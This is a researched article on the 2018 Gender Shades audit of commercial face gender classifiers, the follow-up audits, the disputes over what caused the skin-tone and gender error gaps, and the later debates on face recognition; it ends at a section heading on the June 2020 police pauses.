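# Gender Shades and skin-tone disparities, from face classifiers to multimodal models

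## The 2018 audit: design, results and limits

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph of their face. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, carried it out with Timnit Gebru, who worked on it as a graduate student at Stanford and had joined Microsoft Research by the time the paper came out in February 2018. They ran portraits of 1,270 members of parliament through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, mislabelling between 20.8% and 34.7% of them, while none mislabelled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

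The project grew out of repeated problems Buolamwini had with facial software. While building an interactive art installation, she found that its commercial face-tracking software did not work reliably on darker-skinned people, and her team had to rely on a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate the piece, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. She later submitted her profile picture to several demonstrations of facial software. Two detected no face and two got her gender wrong, she writes on the project's question-and-answer page, MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*. She could not tell from one face whether the problem was specific to her features or more general, so she set out to test a large group.

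The result matters well beyond software that guesses gender. Many general AI models are now multimodal, meaning they take images as well as text, and people ask them to describe whoever is in the picture. Such a model can score well on average while performing badly for one group. Buolamwini and Gebru addressed this problem with intersectional evaluation, reporting results for combinations of attributes, such as darker-skinned women, as well as for women and for darker-skinned people separately. Researchers who test current image generators still treat the audit as a starting point, for instance in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026).

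### Facial analysis and face recognition

Gender Shades examined facial analysis, although news stories often present it as a study of face recognition. Facial analysis estimates something about a face, such as gender, age or expression, from a single picture and without identifying anyone. Face recognition compares pictures to establish identity. The comparison is one-to-one when a phone checks its owner's face before unlocking, and one-to-many when police search a gallery of photographs for a suspect.

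A gender classifier can attach the wrong label to a face, whereas a recognition system can match two different people (a false match) or fail to match two pictures of the same person (a false non-match). Buolamwini and Gebru's test set has only one picture of each person, so it offers no second picture to match. Buolamwini (2017) listed this limitation in her master's thesis, *Gender Shades*.

The confusion between gender classification, which the audit tested, and facial recognition dates from the first headlines. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) point to a New York Times article on the audit titled "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". ITIF, a technology policy think tank, makes the same complaint about coverage of the follow-up audit in *Note to Press* (2019). The confusion persists in *Black Migrants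 Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), which links to the 2018 paper as evidence that facial recognition has been less accurate on darker-skinned faces.

Support for their claim comes from other studies. Qiu and colleagues summarise a large test of recognition algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found lower accuracy for women than for men and for African Americans than for Caucasians. Buolamwini also told MIT News that the same data-driven techniques underlie both gender classification and the identification of suspects. However, the 34.7% rate of wrong gender labels cannot be used to estimate how often a police search returns the wrong person.

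Qiu and colleagues tested whether gender classification errors are connected to face recognition errors, using three gender classifiers, two recognition systems and a large collection of mugshot-style photographs. When two pictures showed different people and only one had the wrong gender label, the recognition systems scored the faces as less alike, which made a false match less likely. Pairs in which both labels were wrong scored as more alike, but such pairs were rare. In comparisons between pictures of the same person, people whose photographs received a mixture of right and wrong gender labels had more false non-matches. Gender errors and recognition errors are therefore related, but neither can be inferred directly from the other.

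### How Buolamwini and Gebru built the test

The audit needed photographs of people whose group was known, and Buolamwini and Gebru chose to group people by skin type rather than race. People who identify as Black in the United States have a wide range of skin tones, so a test set of lighter-skinned Black people would be a poor test of how software handles darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Skin tone directly affects photographs too, because manufacturers often calibrate default camera settings to expose lighter skin well, and a badly exposed picture is harder for software to analyse.

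Buolamwini and Gebru labeled skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge how skin responds to ultraviolet light and hence the risk of skin cancer. Its six types range from type I, which burns very easily and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. They called types I to III lighter and types IV to VI darker.

They then applied the scale to two existing test sets and found that both consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. IJB-A, which NIST released in 2015 and intended to be geographically diverse, contained 500 public figures, of whom 79.6% were lighter-skinned. Adience, a 2014 collection for testing gender and age classifiers, was 86.2% lighter-skinned among the 2,194 people whose pictures were clear enough to label. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience, so a classifier could misclassify all of them and still be more than 90%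 accurate on either set.

So Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB). They used members of parliament because these are public figures whose official portraits are on government websites, mostly free of restrictive licences. They chose countries to get a good share of women and a wide range of skin types. Rwanda had the world's highest proportion of women in parliament, Senegal and South Africa ranked next among African countries, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden combined high rankings with mostly light-skinned populations. The set had 661 people from the three African parliaments and 609 from the European ones. It was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men, a far more even division than in either older collection.

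Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled each portrait for gender and skin type. A board-certified surgical dermatologist then assigned the definitive skin types. The gender labels were based on the person's name, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance in the photograph. The audit merged the six skin types into two groups, partly to limit the effect of labelling errors. Anyone judging skin type from a picture can easily be off by one type, but with two groups that error changes the result only at the boundary between types III and IV. Few people were near that boundary because the countries were chosen towards opposite ends of the scale. In the thesis, which used an earlier round of labels, only 54 of the 1,270 people were type IV.

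Buolamwini and Gebru tested the three services in April and May 2017. They chose Microsoft and IBM for their market share and heavy investment in AI. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tend to do better on their own populations, and they wanted to see whether gender classifiers show the same pattern. They could test this only partly, because their photos came from six African and Nordic parliaments. Google offered no public gender classifier at the time. None of the three companies documented how well its classifier did on any existing gender benchmark. Buolamwini explains in her thesis that she used the services' default settings, as a developer in a hurry would.

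### What the averages concealed

Taken over all 1,270 faces, the services look respectable. Microsoft's was right 93.7% of the time, Face++'s 90.0% and IBM's 87.9%. Buolamwini and Gebru's breakdown gives the share of each group that each service labelled wrongly, here called the subgroup error rate:

| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
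|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

PPB has about 271 darker-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. IBM's service got the gender wrong for about 94 of those women and about one of those men. Its error gap, the difference in error rate between the worst-served and best-served subgroups, was 34.4 percentage points. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the faces but between 61.0% and 72.4% of the errors, depending on which of the three services was tested.

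A breakdown by one attribute at a time would have missed much of this. Microsoft's service mislabelled 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women. The single-attribute figures for Face++ are even more misleading. Its error rate was lowest for darker-skinned men, yet it was 16.5% for darker-skinned people as a whole, against 4.7% for lighter-skinned people, because almost all the errors on darker-skinned people were on women.

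Dividing the faces into narrower groups revealed even higher error rates. For women with type VI skin, the darkest on the scale, MIT News reported that two of the services had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing randomly between two labels.

With a sample of 271 people, an error rate near 35% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. The difference between IBM's 34.7% and Face++'s 34.5% is therefore well within sampling error, but a 34-point gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men is far too large for sampling error to explain.

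### A check on the metric

The paper's results table appears to swap the names of two columns, positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate, which affects what the headline numbers mean. PPV is the share of faces labeled "female" that belong to women. The true positive rate is the share of women whom the software labels female. The two can differ a good deal, and simple arithmetic on Microsoft's results shows which column is which.

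PPB contains 566 women and 704 men. Microsoft's service mislabelled 10.7% of the women (about 61) and 2.6% of the men (about 18). It therefore labelled about 523 faces female, of which about 505 were women. That is 96.5%, calculated from unrounded counts.

That 96.5% is the positive predictive value (PPV). The paper's table lists it as the true positive rate, and lists 89.3%, the share of women labelled correctly, as the PPV. Two other passages also suggest that the labels are swapped. In the paper's text, Buolamwini and Gebru take the high "true positive rates" for women to mean that a prediction of "female" is more likely to be correct than a prediction of "male", which describes predictive value. Buolamwini's thesis, whose figures differ slightly, gives 89.46% for women under Microsoft's service in a row headed "Classified Female".

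The paper mislabels its error rate as one minus PPV, but its headline figures are correct as ordinary subgroup error rates. IBM's 34.7% means that its service classified about a third of darker-skinned women as men. Under the paper's definition, it would mean that about a third of the darker-skinned faces the service classified as female belonged to men.

Microsoft's service mostly erred by classifying women as men, and when it labeled a face female, it was nearly always right. Face++'s errors were skewed further in the same direction, with 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men misclassified.

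### Could the photographs explain the gap?

Most of the darker-skinned people in PPB come from African parliaments and most of the lighter-skinned people from European ones. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, and the pictures from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in lighting. If poor pictures caused the errors, skin type itself might have no effect on the software's accuracy.

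To test whether image quality explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits. These were comparable in resolution to the European ones, had the most consistent pose and lighting in the set, and included both darker-skinned (79.2%) and lighter-skinned (20.8%) members. If image quality were the cause, the gap should have been smaller in this group. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, about 37 out of 154, and none of the other 283 members. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of the darker-skinned women and IBM 33.1%, close to their rates for darker-skinned women in the full set.

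This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that differences between national photo archives produced the result. It is weaker evidence against a camera effect, because a single studio with a single camera can still expose darker faces less well than lighter ones. Microsoft's service correctly classified all 192 darker-skinned South African men, whom the same studio photographed, but that doesn't rule out an exposure problem. A classifier that tends to label poorly exposed faces male would get those men right regardless. The lighter-skinned comparison group is also small, with only about 27 women.

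Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that skin tone may not be solely responsible for the differences in error rates, because darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were underrepresented in the companies' training pictures. Other researchers soon took up that question. Among them, Muthukumar and colleagues (2018) collected their own approximation of PPB from the same six parliaments for *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*.

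### Limits of the audit

The audit used binary gender labels because each service returned only "male" or "female". None of the companies explained whether this meant biological sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled people by perceived gender and called the binary scheme reductionist. An error in the audit is therefore a disagreement between the software and a human judgement based on names, titles and faces. That judgement is probably reliable for parliamentarians with published biographies, but the method cannot measure how the software treats transgender or non-binary people.

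The Fitzpatrick scale measures skin tone less well than its medical origin suggests. As Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged, three of its six types can apply to people perceived as White, which leaves only coarse divisions for everyone else. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) repeats the criticism. Many newer studies instead use the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale, which describes how skin looks, whereas the Fitzpatrick scale describes how it reacts to the sun. But lighting still affects labels made from photographs. According to *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), a person at step 10 of the Monk scale can look like step 3 under intense light. PPB's official portraits reduce this problem but do not remove it.

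Skin colour also varies in ways that a light-to-dark scale does not measure. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) added a measure of hue, from red to yellow, and found biases in datasets and models that a light-to-dark scale alone had missed. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) warns that groupings like the audit's two skin-tone categories treat everyone within a group as if the software served them equally well. The audit's averages did hide differences within a group. Two services had error rates above 46% for women with type VI skin, but no more than 34.7% for darker-skinned women overall.

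PPB is narrow in other ways. Its subjects are all adult politicians, none of them from parliaments in Asia or the Americas. They posed facing the camera in steady light, with neutral or smiling expressions. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

Gender Shades also counted every label equally, however uncertain the software was. This matters only for IBM, because Microsoft's and Face++'s services did not return a confidence score with each label. IBM's scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a cautious developer could have discarded some doubtful labels. But that would have left darker-skinned women without a label more often than lighter-skinned people.

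Finally, the audit covers one task, on three products as they were offered in the spring of 2017. It has become difficult to repeat exactly. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, from the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, explains that the group no longer distributes the portraits because European data-protection law now covers many of them. The group said it would instead release the services' original responses, so that other researchers can recompute the 2017 figures without the portraits.

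## The follow-up audit and the dispute over causes, 2018–2020

Before publishing their results, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 19 December 2017, with all company names removed. On 9 February 2018 the New York Times reported the results with the companies named, and the conference presentation followed on 24 February. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, describe this as a structured disclosure procedure. It resembles how security researchers report a software flaw, giving the maker time to respond and then publishing even if the maker has already fixed the problem.

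All three companies released new versions of their services, IBM in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Face++ in 190. Counted from the December notice, those periods end in late February 2018 for IBM and late June 2018 for the other two.

### The August 2018 re-test

On 21 August 2018, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of Toronto, ran PPB through the three updated services. They also tested two services that the first audit had not covered, Amazon's Rekognition and one from Kairos, a small face recognition company that had responded publicly to Gender Shades. They added Rekognition because Amazon was promoting it to police.

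| Service | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.52% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 16.97% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37% | 8.7% |

Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women fell by more than 90%, Face++'s by almost as much and IBM's by about half. IBM's service still mislabelled about 46 of the 271 darker-skinned women in PPB, and Amazon's mislabelled about 85. All five services still had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women and their lowest on lighter-skinned men. Amazon and Kairos mislabelled no lighter-skinned men, so the gap between the two groups was 31.37 percentage points for Amazon and 22.50 for Kairos. IBM's gap had shrunk from 34.4 points to 16.71.

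The companies reduced their total error by 5.7 to 8.3 points while narrowing the gap, as expected given that darker-skinned women had accounted for most of the mistakes.

### Did public naming cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini think the audit caused much of the improvement, and that naming several competitors at once put pressure on each of them to keep up. Some direct evidence supports this. Raji and Buolamwini (2022) point out in *Actionable Auditing, Revisited* that Microsoft and IBM both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The largest gains were also for the group the audit had singled out.

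The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested those two services on PPB in 2017. If Amazon's Rekognition had mislabelled 49% of darker-skinned women that year, it would have improved by as many percentage points as IBM's service, even though the original audit had not named Amazon. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they cannot judge how fast the unnamed companies improved. They still conclude that the audit was much more effective at reducing disparities in the products it named, but their data cannot establish this.

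The audit may have hastened IBM's release of its new service or changed what IBM tested for, but it probably did not start the project. In a February 2018 statement quoted by Quartz, IBM said it had been working on the new service's accuracy for nine months, with different training data. That would put the start around May 2017, about seven months before IBM received the paper. IBM also told MIT News that the new model was not specifically a response to Buolamwini's paper.

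The companies may also have tuned their products to this particular test. Raji and Buolamwini had not given PPB to any company between the two audits, but the published paper described it well enough for others to rebuild it, and IBM did. A service could therefore become very good at PPB's portraits while improving much less on ordinary photographs. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge this possibility and propose a second balanced test set as the remedy.

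IBM was on friendly terms with the auditors. The company said "a very fruitful relationship" with them had informed its new database of one million images for studying the diversity of faces, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). But IBM built the database from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and Raji and Buolamwini object that the people who uploaded them could not have consented to their use in a face recognition dataset.

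### IBM's 3.46% and the cases left out

On its own reconstruction of PPB, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, a tenth of what Buolamwini and Gebru had measured in 2017. That would fit the nearly tenfold fall in error that IBM was advertising by June 2018, as reported in The Mercury News' *Less biased facial recognition?* (2018). In their re-test, however, Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%, about half the 2017 rate.

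They trace the discrepancy to confidence scores. IBM counted only the answers its service gave with more than 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer, using whichever label scored higher.

Discarding low-confidence answers can lower a classifier's error rate without improving the classifier. These answers are usually wrong more often than the rest, so discarding them removes a larger share of the errors than of the total. Of the 271 answers for women, 46 were wrong. If a 99% threshold discarded 100 of these answers, including 40 wrong ones (both hypothetical figures), six errors would remain among 171 answers, a rate of 3.5%. The classifier would give 165 women a correct label instead of 225, and 100 women would get no label.

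A threshold can still be sensible, for instance when a person checks the doubtful cases. But an error rate calculated this way means little unless the company also reports how many people in each group received no answer.

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM Research ran the August 2018 version of IBM's service on their approximation of PPB and counted every answer. The service misclassified 17.5% of the darker-skinned women, nearly the same error rate as in the re-test.

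Raji and Buolamwini's figures also omit some cases. When a service found no face in a portrait, they excluded it from the calculation, so failed detections did not count as errors. The effect seems to have been small in absolute terms, but it matters for the best result. Microsoft's reported error rate was 1.52%. Four errors among 271 women would be 1.48%, but four among 263 or 264 would be 1.52%, which suggests that Microsoft's service found no face in seven or eight of the portraits. Counting those as failures would raise its rate to a little over 4%, still a large improvement on 20.8%.

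### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the re-test the day after its publication in January 2019. Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division AWS, called it misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He also said that Amazon had been unable to reproduce the results and that the researchers had not accepted its offers to collaborate.

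One of his complaints was that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an outdated version of Rekognition, since Amazon had made significant improvements in November. They ran their test in August, so he was right that it did not measure the newest version. Buolamwini replied that some customers still used older versions and asked how many had adopted the new one, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

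Wood also complained that the study did not state its confidence threshold, and wrote that results were much different at the recommended level. But the 99% threshold he cited is Amazon's advice to police who use face recognition to identify people, not advice about gender labels. Buolamwini answered that users often keep the default settings, and that a wrong answer can still get a high confidence score. IBM's service had shown this problem. Muthukumar and colleagues found that it gave almost all darker-skinned women an extreme score, whether it classified them as women or men.

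The only police client that Amazon had acknowledged, the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, did not follow the advice either. It told the news site Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Menegus's Gizmodo article, *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined*, contrasted this statement with Amazon's defence. The office later said that it used Rekognition only to generate leads and that officers made the decisions.

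Wood's broadest objection was that facial analysis and face recognition rest on completely different technology and training data, so a test of gender labels is no evidence about identification. In April 2019, 26 researchers, including Gebru, answered him in an open letter. Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner* reported that the signatories also included Yoshua Bengio, a recent Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, the signatories argued that developers can use face recognition datasets to train facial analysis models, and that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other".

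Wood was right that gender classification errors do not measure recognition errors, and later work by Qiu and colleagues supports this. But the signatories also had a point, since they claimed only that bias in one task is a reason to look for bias in the other. In NIST's 2019 test of 189 recognition algorithms, which Raji and Buolamwini cite, false matches in one-to-one comparisons were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for Caucasian faces, depending on the algorithm. The rates were often highest for African American women. These figures describe the industry as a whole, so they do not show how Rekognition performed.

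AWS had run its own test of the new version's gender classifier on more than 12,000 pictures, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Samples of that size would easily reveal a gap of 30 points, so if the test was sound, the November version must have done much better on those pictures than the August version did on PPB. But Wood gave no error rates, and Buolamwini objected that outsiders could not check the result without details of the dataset. The letter's signatories added that ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

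To test face recognition, AWS searched for parliamentarians' portraits in a collection of one million other images and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. Wood did not report how many true matches the same threshold would have missed. A stricter threshold rejects more genuine matches as well as false ones, so either number alone is a poor measure of accuracy.

The signatories asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, but Amazon did not pause those sales until June 2020. Buolamwini took the argument to Congress in May 2019. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she treated recognition as one of a wider set of facial analysis tasks and asked lawmakers to regulate all of them. She also warned that even a gap of a few percentage points affects many people once a company applies its software to millions of faces.

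### Is skin tone itself the cause?

The re-test used the same portraits as the first audit, so Microsoft's 2018 result suggests that the pictures contained enough information to classify almost everyone correctly, even if some were poorly exposed. Raji and Buolamwini draw this conclusion and add that the updates appear to have relied on better training data, although none of the companies disclosed exactly what it had changed.

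The cause of the 2017 classifiers' errors is harder to establish. Testing whether skin tone itself was responsible requires changing it while keeping everything else the same. Researchers at IBM and Amazon, two of the companies under criticism, each tried a version of this test.

Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether altering skin tone in real photographs changed IBM's gender score, which runs from 0 for female to 1 for male. They separated each portrait into one channel for brightness and two for colour. Almost all the variation between lighter and darker skin lay in the brightness channel, so they lightened or darkened faces by changing brightness. One method shifted every brightness value by the same amount. A slower, more realistic method reshaped the distribution of brightness values to match that of a target skin type.

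Changing the skin tone in the photographs usually had little effect on the classification. Lightening the faces of the 212 darker-skinned women changed the scores by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of them with the simple method and 76.6% with the realistic one. It corrected the labels of five women with the simple method and nine with the realistic one. Darkening the faces of the 296 lighter-skinned women caused no new errors with one method and two with the other. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

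"Minimal" fairly describes the effect on the group as a whole but slightly understates the effect on the errors. The nine women are 4% of the darker-skinned women but roughly a quarter of those the service had mislabelled. With the realistic method, the average change in score was small, but its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The experiment also cannot test for a camera effect, because brightening a finished photograph does not restore facial detail lost to underexposure.

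Muthukumar and colleagues next looked at hair, because most of the darker-skinned women whom IBM's service misclassified as men had short hair. The service correctly classified 75% of darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair, compared with 90% and 99.5% of lighter-skinned women. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women in their dataset (72%) than among the lighter-skinned women (46%). However, hair length can account for only part of the gap. These percentages imply that if both groups had had the lighter-skinned women's mix of hair lengths, the 15-point gap would have shrunk by about 4 points.

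To remove hair altogether, the researchers cropped the pictures to the face and trained new classifiers on features extracted from the crops. One correctly classified 66.3% of darker-skinned women and 80.6% of lighter-skinned women, so a gap can arise without any information about hair. This does not show that IBM's commercial service ignored hair, since these were different classifiers.

Muthukumar and colleagues attributed the errors to facial structure and make-up. They trained another classifier on pictures of celebrities and searched for the smallest parts of each image that were enough on their own to produce its label. For women these were the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up, and for men the nose and forehead. They reasoned that a classifier trained mainly on women of European descent would rely on features that are less typical of women of African descent. This is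 plausible, but they never altered facial structure or make-up to see whether the errors changed.

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment that would be difficult with photographs. All four authors had ties to AWS. They used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces. The faces in each set combined light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and a male or female appearance, while other features stayed as constant as the generator allowed. Human annotators rated each face for gender, skin tone, hair length, age, make-up, facial hair and smiling, and their judgement of gender served as the correct answer. After removing unrealistic or ambiguous faces and those of children and teenagers, the researchers had 5,335 images.

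They tested two classifiers they had trained on public datasets, partly because commercial services can change without notice. On a replica of PPB, both made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on anyone else, as the commercial services had. On the artificial faces, both made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired ones. Changing the skin tone of these faces had no consistent effect.

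The researchers also estimated the effect of each feature with a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. If *p* is the probability that the classifier gets a face wrong, the model is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β₁₇*x*₁₇

Each *x* is 1 if the face has a certain feature, such as dark skin or short hair, and 0 otherwise. Each β estimates how much that feature changes the log odds of an error when the others stay fixed. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had significant effects, but the effect of skin tone was negligible. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that a bias related to hair length had looked like a bias related to skin tone in PPB because the two are correlated in its portraits.

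That conclusion depends on how well the artificial faces stand in for real ones. The generator tended to produce Caucasian-looking faces, and the researchers could not tell which kinds of face it was unable to produce. Darkening the skin of such a face does not give it the other features common among Rwandan or Senegalese women, which are the features Muthukumar and colleagues suspected. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. As Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier could use the earrings as a clue, which would make it appear more accurate on darker-skinned women than it is.

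The two studies agree that changing only the skin tone in a finished image has little effect on gender classifiers, but their results differ for women with the same hair length. Balakrishnan and colleagues found little difference by skin tone among these women, whereas in the other study IBM's service correctly classified 75% of short-haired darker-skinned women and 90% of short-haired lighter-skinned women. Real women in those two groups differ in more than skin tone, so facial structure and make-up could explain the remaining gap, but neither study establishes this. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) still listed the lack of understanding of causes among the main limitations of the research.

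Neither experiment contradicts Gender Shades. Buolamwini and Gebru measured error rates for groups of real people and warned against attributing the whole difference to skin tone. Balakrishnan and colleagues present their result as a test of a different claim, that performance changes when only skin colour changes. If the software classifies a darker-skinned woman as a man, it has made an error whether the cause is her skin, her hair or her cheekbones.

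These findings also do not carry over to face recognition. Buolamwini's testimony cites a government-backed study of 11 commercial recognition systems in which skin reflectance, a measure of how much light the skin returns to the camera, affected accuracy more than any other factor examined. Those systems photographed live people, so any detail lost during capture would affect the results. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, a 2023 study, adapted the artificial-face method to recognition.

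The cause of the disparities matters because it affects how developers should fix the software. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend training on more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, whereas the PPB results alone would suggest adding darker-skinned women. Muthukumar and colleagues recommend training pictures that vary by ethnicity, profession, culture and income, because celebrities don't look like most people. In practice the recommendations overlap. Most of the darker-skinned women in the IBM researchers' version of PPB had short hair, and none were included for being film stars, so adding photographs of women like them would partly meet all three recommendations.

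## From correcting classifiers to refusing requests, 2019–2023

By October 2019, Microsoft's gender classifier was making about one mistake in 1,600 photographs, and Amazon's was making about four. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested both services on pictures of 80 celebrities, divided into four equal groups of darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. They also tested Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, and included tasks other than gender, such as age, where they allowed a margin of eight years.

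| Service | Accuracy on gender | Gap on gender | Accuracy on age | Gap on age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 99.94% | 0.25 points | 74.09% | 29.47 points |
| Amazon | 99.75% | 0.50 points | 58.40% | 29.10 points |
| Clarifai | 85.97% | 19.10 points | 55.24% | 11.21 points |

Every gap in the table is between darker-skinned women and the best-served group.

Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed the gap on the task that auditors had publicised, but both still had gaps of about 29 points on age estimation. Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may push companies to fix only what the audits measure. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers had no earlier age results for comparison, so the age gap may have been shrinking too. The women's ages could also explain part of the difference, since the lighter-skinned women in the set were 32 on average and the darker-skinned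 women 37, and some ages may be harder for the software to estimate than others.

### Why equal accuracy was not enough

Raji and colleagues also questioned whether companies should be improving gender classifiers at all. In their view, classifying people by gender does harm even when the result is correct, because it can reinforce stereotypes about how men and women look and excludes people who are neither. They worried that auditing these classifiers might make the task seem acceptable.

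Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested how two-category gender classifiers handle people who do not fit the categories. They collected 2,450 Instagram portraits, 350 for each of seven self-applied gender hashtags, and ran them through classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the four services were right for 98.3% of pictures tagged as women and 97.6% of those tagged as men, but only 87.3% for trans women and 70.5% for trans men. Amazon's service was right for 61.7% of the trans men. The researchers set accuracy at zero for people who had tagged themselves agender, genderqueer or non-binary, because every service could answer only "male" or "female".

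People who use a hashtag such as #transman are not a random sample of trans men, so the 70.5% may not hold for trans men in general. The zero would be the same for any sample, because a classifier cannot give an answer that its designers left out. More varied training pictures might help it recognise more trans men as men, but no amount of data would add the missing answer. Scheuerman and colleagues therefore asked developers to consider dropping gender classification. They proposed labelling visible features such as beards and make-up instead, which they thought might suit customers better, because a cosmetics advertiser wants to reach everyone who wears make-up. They also warned against training software to recognise trans people for the sake of inclusion, since a hostile government could use it.

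The objection to face recognition concerns surveillance. Police could track people at a protest more effectively with a system that identifies everyone equally well. Gebru argued in June 2020 that face recognition should be banned because even a perfect system can be misused, VentureBeat reported. Efforts to equalise accuracy can themselves extend surveillance. Raji and colleagues cite a startup that signed a deal with Zimbabwe's government to harvest millions of citizens' faces from sources including security cameras and a national database, without seeking their active consent.

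Several proposed laws would have made audits such as Gender Shades a condition for approving the technology. Raji and colleagues opposed this. They called their own test "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over" and argued that audit results can justify stopping a product but not releasing it.

### NIST's test of face recognition

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) at NIST tested whether face recognition had disparities like those auditors had found in gender classifiers. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US government files of mugshots, immigration and visa applications, and border crossings.

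False non-matches usually varied between demographic groups by a factor of less than 3, while false matches varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China reversed this pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. But some developers' algorithms for searching large galleries had no detectable difference in false matches between groups, so large disparities are not inevitable.

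Grother and colleagues grouped people by sex, age and race or country of birth. They did not try to relate errors to skin tone, so their study cannot show whether darker skin itself caused any of the false matches. The study also does not cover Rekognition. A NIST spokesperson told VentureBeat in June 2020 that Amazon had not submitted an algorithm.

The study also supports the case against judging a system by accuracy alone, because the consequences of an error depend on how people use it. A false match may let a stranger through a security check, while in a search for passport fraud it may lead to a false accusation or a deportation. Some investigators set their software to return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, however weak the resemblance. Grother and colleagues point out that the algorithm's false match rate then makes no practical difference, and that the outcome depends on the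 person who reviews the list.

### The police pauses of June 2020

Three companies announced limits on face recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd.

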